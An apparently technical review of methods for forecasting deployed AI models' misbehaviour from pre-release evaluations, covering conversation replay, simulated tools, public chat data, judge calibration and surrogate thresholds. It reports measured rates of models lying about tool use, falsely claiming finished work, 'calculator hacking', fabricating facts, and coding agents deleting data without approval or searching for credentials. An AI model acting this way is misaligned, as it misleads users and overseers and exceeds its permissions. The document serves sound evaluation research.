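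Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of people without models and 27 percent of people with them would complete the sequence, so they overestimated both how many people would finish and how much the models would help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer, whereas written benchmarks use precise questions from experts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better.

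Other tests suggest a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with a model as with the internet alone. It also quotes AISI's finding that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results are compatible with the trial, since writing a workable plan is one step towards carrying it out and the studies may have used different models.

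The models in the trial are more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. A developer can't use the trial to estimate how much more the newer models would help a novice, because it provides only one measured effect to compare with the written scores. If a new model scores 20 points higher on a biology test, nobody can tell from these data whether the completion rate would stay near 5 percent or rise several-fold.

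## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

A developer that already has users can replay their real conversations instead of having a model invent prompts or simulate a customer. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts on the GPT-5 series of ChatGPT models by measuring the same behaviours in real traffic once each model was in use.

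### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
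4. **Forecast.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the judge's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same judge, with the same instructions, labels the new model's real replies.

The last step makes the test a prediction that can turn out wrong. In a forum post about the work, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

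The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A GPT-5 judge checked replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine were forms of misalignment, such as making up a tool's result.

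Because the same judge supplies both the forecast and the outcome, the method predicts how often that judge will flag real replies, not how many users will come to harm. If the judge misses half the cases of some behaviour before release, it will probably miss about half after release too, so the forecast will still look accurate.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic. They registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they couldn't have adjusted these forecasts to fit the results. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which were not significantly better than those from either of the two simpler methods used for comparison.

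There is little evidence yet on how well the audit works. When the researchers ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the evidence is limited to one known problem, which the audit found in hindsight.

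### How often the direction was right

One of the simpler methods uses difficult prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these in its release decisions. They cover nine of the behaviours, and with three changes of model, that gives 27 rises or falls to predict.

When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right for 84 percent of changes that large.

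The first two percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 out of 10 predictions right and the difficult prompts get 7 out of 10.

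A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about what you'd expect from chance.

The developer does know how large a change the simulation predicts. In the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That is a good record, but one of the two errors was serious. The simulated rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 14.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 to 6.2 for GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 19.7 to 24.9.

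The 27 predictions aren't independent. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a fall in all nine behaviours, so a single fault in how it ran that model could have affected all nine predictions. The difficult prompts also came from real users, so the comparison doesn't show whether replay is better than prompts written by a model.

### What lies behind the correlation of 0.91

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates with real ones for 20 behaviours in each of three releases. Across these 60 pairs, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

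Much of that correlation may reflect that some behaviours are always more common than others. GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work that it hadn't in 259 of every 100,000 replies, but gave unsafe answers about self-harm in only 4. Anyone who had seen the figures for GPT-5.2 could have predicted that difference. GPT-5.4's real rates have a log-scale correlation of 0.88 with the published forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's real rates. Pooling different classes of change in one log has the same effect.

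Comparing predicted changes with real changes removes the constant differences between behaviours. For the 27 changes above, the log-scale correlation is about 0.60 (an R-squared of about 0.36). Noise probably makes this figure too low, because some rates are based on only a few flagged replies, but it is still a better guide than 0.91 to what the simulation adds.

The second simple method makes the same comparison in another way. It predicts that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

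| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation clearly predicted that lying about tools would triple. For calculator hacking, it forecast a rate far below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was higher than GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast.

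To compare the methods overall, the researchers used a score that penalises a forecast p more heavily the less likely it made the observed result. If the judge flags K of N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (P = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better).

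That average depends heavily on the common behaviours. Underestimating a rate by half worsens the score about 100 times as much at 300 per 100,000 as at 3. The simulation would have had the better average if the behaviour of fabricating facts had been excluded. The researchers had first entered GPT-5.2's rate for that behaviour as 74 instead of 268, and correcting that number alone turned the simulation's small average advantage into a small disadvantage.

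The simulation came closer than the old rate to the rate after release for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference follows from how the groups are defined, since the old rate must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second. Still, developers can sometimes foresee a change from the simulation, which they can never do from the old rate alone. A developer could sensibly use the simulation to look for large increases, while expecting the old rate to be about as accurate for most behaviours.

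### Too few releases for a trial-level relationship

Four releases provide only three changes of model, far too few to estimate a trial-level relationship. With three pairs of effects, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Tracking 20 behaviours only adds measurements of the same three changes. All three were also within one company's series of models, so they offer little evidence about a different kind of change, such as fine-tuning for customer support.

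The real changes are also imperfect measurements of the new model's effect. Without an A/B test, the researchers had to compare GPT-5.4's users with GPT-5.2's users from earlier months, who may have asked for different things. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models, although the largest shifts between models exceeded the largest weekly ones. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of the weekly variation. So when a forecast differs modestly from the real change, the simulation may have estimated the model's effect correctly while something else about the traffic changed.

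### Old conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. Suppose the bank replays old conversations with its new chatbot and forecasts 10 harmful replies per 100,000, but the real rate turns out to be 40. After the release, the bank can replay the new chatbot's own conversations. If this gives a rate of 16, then

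total error = 16/10 × 40/16 = 1.6 × 2.5 = 4.

The factor of 1.6 comes from using old conversations and the factor of 2.5 from the environment, because the chatbot and the conversations are now the same in both measurements. One error can raise the estimate while the other lowers it, so that they partly cancel, which would make a forecast look better than the simulation behind it.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the rate of calculator hacking. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Environment errors are easier to fix than errors from the conversations themselves, because a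 developer can't collect conversations with a model that nobody has used yet.

A developer can also measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the replayed rate with the real one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment in ChatGPT. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of the errors for misalignment.

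The same card compares a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one, instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that this sometimes helps. The forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000, and the real rate was 63.4. The simulated rate for GPT-5.2 had also been too low, at 37.6 against a real 56.0. Scaling the forecast by the same ratio gives 36.5 × 56.0/37.6 = 54, which is much closer. For sexual content, the same adjustment lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110.

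The paired simulations predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40 percent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, though still in only 0.07 percent of replies. On the difficult prompts for the same category, Sol was marginally safer than GPT-5.5, so a developer who relied on those prompts alone would have had no reason to expect an increase. The predicted increase could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories.

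Improving the simulation can make validation harder. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. As a result, the release did not add the expected fourth pair of effects. A developer that wants a long validation record should keep the old version of its simulation running until it has scored the forecasts made with that version.

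### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files or contacting other computers. The developer usually can't restore all of those files and computers to their earlier state, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

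Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the tool simulator four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any temporary failure.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy and return what actually happens.
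- **A database of past tool calls and responses,** which shows what real output looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.**

A judge model then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent with all four, which is almost exactly chance. In later tests with a newer judge, the figure was 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

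Realism of this kind is desirable, but a run can look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Replaying a model on its own past tasks and comparing the simulated and real misalignment rates is more informative. OpenAI reports that when the researchers did this with GPT-5.4, the two rates were just about within each other's margins of error.

In one comparison between models, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often than GPT-5.5 take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. Encouragingly, OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff using Sol. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based purely on the old model's traffic.

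For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, the simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 flags for such actions, compared with 73 for Sol. If we treat the two counts as independent, the reduction is between about 30 and 70 percent. It was just as large among tasks in which neither model mentioned being evaluated. However, flags for searching for credentials became more common even though the total fell. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use within the company, where the tasks differ from those of outside customers.

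The digital bank Nubank uses simulated tools to screen out bad candidates for its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the agents receive invented tool responses in the same format as the real ones. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulation has exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank still decides on deployment from results with real customers, so the simulation doesn't need to produce accurate rates.

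### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, which is significantly better than chance but not accurate enough to settle a close decision.

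A companion study by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covered five OpenAI models. Across models and behaviours, WildChat rates correlated with real rates at 0.65. Some behaviours are consistently more common than others, which could raise that figure, so the researchers also ranked the models separately for each behaviour and found an average rank correlation of 0.57. WildChat therefore provides some information about how models differ, even though its conversations were two to three years old.

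Replaying conversations does much worse at forecasting behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. For six of these, including lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the judge increased the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

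Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies, and compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing whether models deceive or resist oversight in invented high-stakes scenarios. The rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, which is remarkable given that the WildChat prompts are everyday questions. This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about rare, serious misconduct. The researchers consider it at least as cautious to suppose that both tests mostly measure a general quality that improves from one generation of models to the next. In that case, fine-tuning that made a model more deceptive without affecting its everyday answers could change its Petri score but not its WildChat score.

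## Correcting synthetic results with a small real sample

In OpenAI's replay study, one judge model produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so its mistakes affect both. A developer that pays people to label some of the same replies can measure those mistakes and subtract them. If the developer also has real outcomes from earlier versions, it can try to learn how results with simulated customers relate to results with real ones, but this second correction needs much stronger assumptions.

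### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the bank's judge marks 2.0 percent of 10,000 replies as unsafe. People then label another 500 replies, picked at random from the same source, and the judge labels those 500 too.

| | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 8 | 2 |
| Judge: safe | 8 | 482 |

People mark 16 of the 500 as unsafe and the judge marks 10, so the judge's rate is too low by 6 in 500, or 1.2 percentage points. Adding this to the 2.0 percent gives a corrected rate of 3.2 percent.

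Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea into a general method. Let f be the judge's label for a reply (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and Y the human label. With N replies that only the judge has labelled and n that people have labelled too,

corrected rate = (average of f over the N replies) − (average of f − Y over the n replies).

Its standard error is √(V(f − Y)/n + V(f)/N), where V is the variance across replies. For the bank this is √(0.0199/500 + 0.0196/10,000), or 0.65 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is 3.2 percent plus or minus about 1.3 points.

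The 500 human labels alone would also have given 3.2 percent, plus or minus 1.5 points. The two estimates match because the judge happened to flag 2.0 percent of both samples. If it had flagged 2.4 percent of the 10,000, the corrected rate would have been 3.6 percent. The judge made the bank's estimate only slightly more precise, since about 740 human labels alone would have given the same interval.

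The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works. A bad judge doesn't bias the result, but it can make it less precise. If the judge had flagged 40 of the 500 replies, with the same 8 in common, the interval would have been plus or minus 2.5 points, far wider than without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.75, which narrows the interval slightly, to plus or minus 1.2 points.

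### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise on their own:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where N is now the total number of replies. The bank's ρ² is 0.39, so its 500 labels are worth about 790. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for at least 0.4 and not bothering with a judge below 0.2.

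ρ² is only 0.39, even though the judge agrees with people on 490 of 500 replies, because nearly all of that agreement is on safe replies. When harm is rare, ρ² is roughly the share of harmful replies that the judge catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are right, here 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with an agreement rate of r can still be wrong about the overall rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 98 percent agreement, uncorrected judge scores therefore guarantee the right order only for models that differ by more than 4 percentage points, and few safety comparisons involve differences that large.

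Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The rare-harm approximation gives a similar limit. If half of the judge's flags are false alarms, ρ² can't be much above 0.5, even if the judge catches every harmful reply. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues saw larger reductions only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

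This is disappointing for the bank, which needed about 100,000 real conversations per version to measure a change of 0.10 points in the harm rate. With a ρ² of 0.4 and unlimited judged conversations, people would still have to label about 60,000 conversations per version.

### Which replies people should label

The labelled replies have to be a random sample, or a sample drawn at known rates that the analyst can correct for by weighting. If the bank's staff checked only flagged replies, they would find the 2 false alarms but none of the 8 misses.

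*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows how easily a developer can misread a sample that isn't random. The researchers had people label 100 replies that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93 percent of the replies, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful replies among the 100 it had called safe. The researchers conclude that their harm rates are mild underestimates. But if the 100 "safe" replies were typical of everything the judge called safe, a measured harm rate of 10 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 22 percent.

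Replacing people with a stronger judge may not help. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people found 10 harmful replies that one judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful replies about which the first judge had been unsure. Ten replies is a tiny sample, but it suggests that judges can miss the same errors, in which case the disagreement between two judges would understate the errors of both.

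Human annotators also disagree. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 1,050 exchanges. One marked 161 (15 percent) as harmful and the other marked 103 (10 percent). Correcting a judge with each annotator's labels would give two different rates, and neither confidence interval would reflect the disagreement.

Arawjo adds that a developer must refine the judge's instructions on separate data. If the developer adjusts the instructions to match the labelled replies, the judge will look more accurate on those replies than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. He recommends at least 30 human labels per version. That may be enough for quality scores, but at a harm rate of 3.2 percent, 30 replies would contain about one unsafe reply.

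When the bank compares two versions, people need to label replies from both. Arawjo shows why with constructed data, in which a new prompt improves written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores showed a difference of −0.08 points. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected difference was 1.43 (0.53 to 2.32). The usual check would have missed the problem, because the judge's agreement with the human scores was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

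### Accurate labels on the wrong inputs

Prediction-powered inference corrects for labelling errors, but its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. The corrected rate describes only that population. If a model wrote the bank's 10,000 prompts, the 3.2 percent is a rate for model-written prompts.

Suppose the generator produced no prompts about overseas transfers, which make up 5 percent of real conversations, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 20 percent of those. If the generated prompts represent everything else perfectly, the real rate is 0.95 × 3.2 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.0 percent. Having people label all 10,000 replies would narrow the interval to about 2.9 to 3.5 percent, which excludes the real rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain differences between populations, but reweighting can't recover a kind of conversation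 that the synthetic evaluation set doesn't contain. If the set contains prompts that no real user would send, reweighting can only give them a weight of zero.

The older literature on surrogates helps explain this limit. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) shows that prediction-powered inference has the same structure as a biostatistical method for studies that take a cheap measurement on everyone and measure an expensive outcome on a random subset. The surrogate doesn't have to satisfy Prentice's condition in such a study, because the real outcomes prevent its errors from biasing the estimate and the surrogate only adds precision. This protection is lost when nobody has observed real outcomes in the population, or under the version, that the developer wants to evaluate.

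### Learning how real outcomes follow from simulated ones

For this harder case, Persson and colleagues learn how human outcomes relate to simulated ones in a past experiment, then apply that relationship to new simulated results. They developed the algebra for simulated A/B tests, but it also applies to evaluating a chatbot that talks to simulated customers.

Let S be the simulated outcome, Y the human one, X the person's characteristics and Z the version. The calibration function is the average human outcome at each simulated outcome, estimated from real people:

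μ(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s].

The estimated effect on people is then the difference between two averages over the new simulated sample:

effect = E[μ(X, S) | Z = 1] − E[μ(X, S) | Z = 0].

Suppose the bank has paired past customers with simulated twins. The chatbot solved the real customer's problem in 50 percent of the pairs where it solved the twin's, and in 30 percent of the pairs where it failed the twin. Fine-tuning then raises its success rate with twins from 60 to 80 percent. The calibrated success rates with real customers are 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 percent before fine-tuning and 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 percent after, so the estimated gain is 4 points, compared with 20 points on the twins. Because calibration corrects for differences in level and scale, the estimate can still be right when the simulator is far too optimistic.

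This method relies on two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition with X added, meaning that among people with the same characteristics and the same simulated outcome, the version makes no further difference to the real outcome. Comparability means that μ is the same in the past human data and the new simulated sample, and that the human data cover the combinations of X and S in the new sample. Persson and colleagues also assume that the simulated people have the same mix of characteristics as the real ones.

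Past data can refute surrogacy, which implies that the prediction errors of μ average zero for each version z:

E[Y | Z = z] = E[μ(X, S) | Z = z].

An average more than about two standard errors from zero counts as a failure, provided μ fits well.

Random variation in the model's answers is another problem, because a calibration fitted to noisy answers is too flat and underestimates the effect. In the simplest linear case, the estimate shrinks by the factor

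R = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance/K),

where K is the number of answers averaged for each person. If signal and noise are equal, R is 0.5 with one answer and 0.91 with ten. This is one of the few problems in the field that a developer can fix just by running the model more often.

### Question headlines at Upworthy

Persson and colleagues tested their method on experiments from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o-mini estimated each headline's click rate ten times, and they averaged its answers. To check whether the model had memorised the headlines, they gave it the first four words of 300 of them and found little sign that it had.

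Real visitors clicked on questions slightly less often.

| Source of estimate | Effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | |
| Raw model responses | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated, straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated, boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw responses had the right sign but recovered only 39 percent of the effect. The two flexible methods, boosted trees and random forests, leave a gap that isn't statistically significant. Persson and colleagues write that these methods close the gap, which is true only in that sense. Their best estimate still misses about a third of the effect, and the data are consistent with a shortfall anywhere from zero to more than four fifths of the effect.

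In a further check, they fitted the calibration on the earliest 80 percent of the tests and predicted click rates in the rest. The straight-line calibration failed, with an average error 3.8 standard errors from zero, while the flexible ones passed, at 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors. They also calculated a worst-case bound on the error from poor overlap between the early and late tests, but the bound was 3.3, which is uninformative because a click rate can't change by more than 1.

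This was a fairly easy test of comparability because, in the main analysis, the calibration data included other question headlines from the same site and period. A developer about to release a new kind of fine-tuning has no equivalent data.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose reusing a calibration across versions of a system, but checking it on each version with a few fresh labels. The method has three steps:

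1. **Calibrate.** A cheap judge scores every reply from a base version, and a trusted source labels a small random share of them. The researchers fit a curve from judge score to trusted label. The curve can only rise, and its average matches the average label. They can also include the reply's length, since judges often favour long replies.
2. **Estimate.** Each new version answers the same prompts, the cheap judge scores the replies, and the curve converts the scores. As in prediction-powered inference, the estimate adds the average error on the labelled replies. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the curve itself.
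3. **Audit.** The trusted source labels 50 to 200 replies from each new version. If the converted scores are wrong on average, the calibration doesn't carry over to that version.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. It compared a base version, Llama 3.3 70B, with four others: a copy with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that deliberately gave unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 was the trusted source, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a more expensive model, not with people.

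Calibration improved rankings slightly. Across all sample sizes and labelling budgets, calibrated scores put 94 percent of pairs of versions in the right order, compared with 91 percent for raw scores. With all the prompts and only 5 percent of the base version's replies labelled, they put 99 percent of pairs in the right order, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label everything. Calibration improved absolute scores much more. The typical error fell from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95 percent intervals around raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

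In the audit, the copy, the larger model and the changed prompt all passed. The unhelpful version failed because the converted scores overrated it by 0.31. The method therefore reports no absolute score for that version, although it still ranks it last. It also gives none when a new version's judge scores fall outside the range that the labels covered, because the curve has no data there. A separate check applies when developers reweight old replies to resemble a new version's instead of generating new ones. Only the copy passed this check. Even with stabilised weights, reweighting ranked the versions no better than chance.

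A deliberately unhelpful chatbot is easy to catch, and none of the five versions was a fine-tuned variant of another. A smaller experiment on programming tasks showed a more realistic failure, in which GPT-4o-mini judged its own code and the calibrated score was 0.065 too high.

The audit also checks only an average. If the converted scores are too harsh on everyday questions and too lenient on scams, the errors can cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the audit within ranges of the score and within groups of users, which takes more labels.

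### Why fine-tuning can break an old calibration

A calibration function gives the probability of harm for a given test result. Fine-tuning can change that probability even if the judge's accuracy stays the same.

Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones. With the old chatbot, 5 percent of replies are harmful. The judge flags 5.9 percent of replies, and 68 percent of those are harmful, as are 1.1 percent of the rest. Fine-tuning then cuts the harm rate to 1 percent. The judge now flags 2.8 percent of replies, but only 29 percent of those are harmful. A calibration based on the old chatbot still applies the 68 percent and 1.1 percent rates, so it estimates a harm rate of 2.9 percent, almost three times the true rate.

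A developer can avoid this error by using the judge's error rates. The flag rate is 0.80p + 0.02(1 − p), where p is the harm rate, and solving for p gives the correct 1 percent. Landesberg and Narayan found the same contrast in a separate experiment on pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. When the first reply had won 30 percent of the pairs in the calibration sample but 51 percent in the test sample, their calibration was off by 0.14, while a correction based on error rates had almost no bias. When the samples matched, their calibration was much more precise than that correction.

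Correcting with error rates works only if those rates stay the same. Fine-tuning can change them too, for instance by making replies more polite or too short for the judge to interpret, in which case both corrections fail.

If the bank fine-tunes its chatbot by letting it practise with simulated customers, the chatbot may learn habits that work only with them, as probably happened with the psychiatric interviewer that trained on simulated patients. Suppose that when the chatbot solves a simulated twin's problem, its chance of solving the real customer's problem is now 42 percent, down from 50. The true success rate is then 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 30 = 39.6 percent. The old calibration predicted a rise from 42 to 46 percent, but real customers get slightly worse service.

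No amount of data from old versions would reveal this, because the calibration was right for those versions. A better predictor would not necessarily help either. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns medical researchers that the properties that make an AI model good at predicting outcomes differ from those that make its predictions a valid surrogate for measuring a treatment's effect. Persson and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the assumptions for a truly new intervention without human outcomes, and they point out that simulation promises the most for such interventions.

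The new data needed depends on which assumption is in doubt. To check whether the judge still labels correctly, people can read the new version's test replies before any customer uses it. Checking whether simulated success still predicts real success requires some customers to use the new version. In the example above, 1,000 customers would be plenty, since at that sample size the predicted rate of 46 percent and the actual rate of 39.6 percent differ by about four standard errors.

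An audit needs far more labelled replies when the harm is rare. If the calibration predicts that 1 percent of replies are harmful and the true rate is 2 percent, an audit of 200 replies will usually miss the difference, because its standard error is about 1 percentage point. Detecting the difference four times out of five would take roughly 1,000 to 1,500 labelled replies. A developer who has collected that many can also use them to correct the estimate by subtracting the average error, as in prediction-powered inference.

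## Turning the relationship into a release decision

A developer who knows that eval effects predict deployment effects with an R-squared of 0.6 still can't tell from that alone whether to release a fine-tuned model that gains 2 points on the eval. Drug researchers had the same problem, so they calculated how large an effect on a surrogate has to be to predict an effect on the real outcome.

### The surrogate threshold effect

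Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure that they thought doctors would find easier to interpret than R-squared. The measure is the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate from which one can predict a non-zero effect on the outcome. An analyst fits a line relating the two effects across past trials, then draws a prediction interval around it to show the range likely to contain the outcome effect in a new trial. The threshold is the surrogate effect at which the lower edge of that interval crosses zero.

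Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, lists the effects of chemotherapy on progression-free survival and overall survival in ten trials of advanced colorectal cancer. An ordinary regression through the ten pairs has an R-squared of 0.93. The lower edge of its 95 percent prediction interval crosses zero at a hazard ratio of about 0.74, so a new drug would have to cut the rate of progression or death by about a quarter before anyone could predict longer survival with that confidence. Three of the ten trials had an effect that large. One of them had an enormous effect, and leaving it out lowers R-squared to 0.55 but moves the threshold only to 0.69, because the scatter around the line hardly changes. (Both thresholds are rough, and probably too strict, because the scatter includes sampling noise in the survival results.)

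*The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) separates three sources of the interval's width. The new trial measures the effect on the surrogate imprecisely, the past trials give only an imprecise estimate of the line, and outcome effects would vary around the line even if it were known perfectly. A threshold based only on the last source describes a surrogate's "potential" validity. Adding the uncertainty about the line gives its "practical" validity, which a surrogate can lack even when it has potential validity. Even with an R-squared near 1, a surrogate is of doubtful use if few drugs ever reach the threshold.

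### Accept, reject or run a trial

Schultzberg adapts the idea to product changes and adds a second threshold for rejecting them. The rule assumes that the true eval and deployment effects in an intervention class follow a joint normal distribution, with a positive relationship between them. If x is the measured eval effect of a new change, the predicted deployment effect is

m(x) = μ_Y + (Ω_SY / A)(x − μ_S),

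and the true effect varies around that prediction with variance v. The developer accepts the change if x is at least

s* = μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) × A / Ω_SY,

and rejects it if x is at most the value that the same formula gives with −z in place of z. Anything in between goes to an A/B test. The symbols are:

- **μ_S and μ_Y:** the average true eval effect and deployment effect in the class.
- **Ω_SY:** the covariance between the two true effects.
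- **A = Ω_SS + σ_S²:** the variance of the true eval effects plus the squared standard error of the new measurement.
- **v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY²/A:** the variance of the deployment effects that remains once x is known.
- **z:** a number from the normal distribution that depends on the tolerated risk, 1.28 for a risk of 10 percent.

The risk is the probability that the deployment effect is zero or negative. It falls as x rises and equals the tolerated level exactly when m(x) = z√v, which gives the formula for s*.

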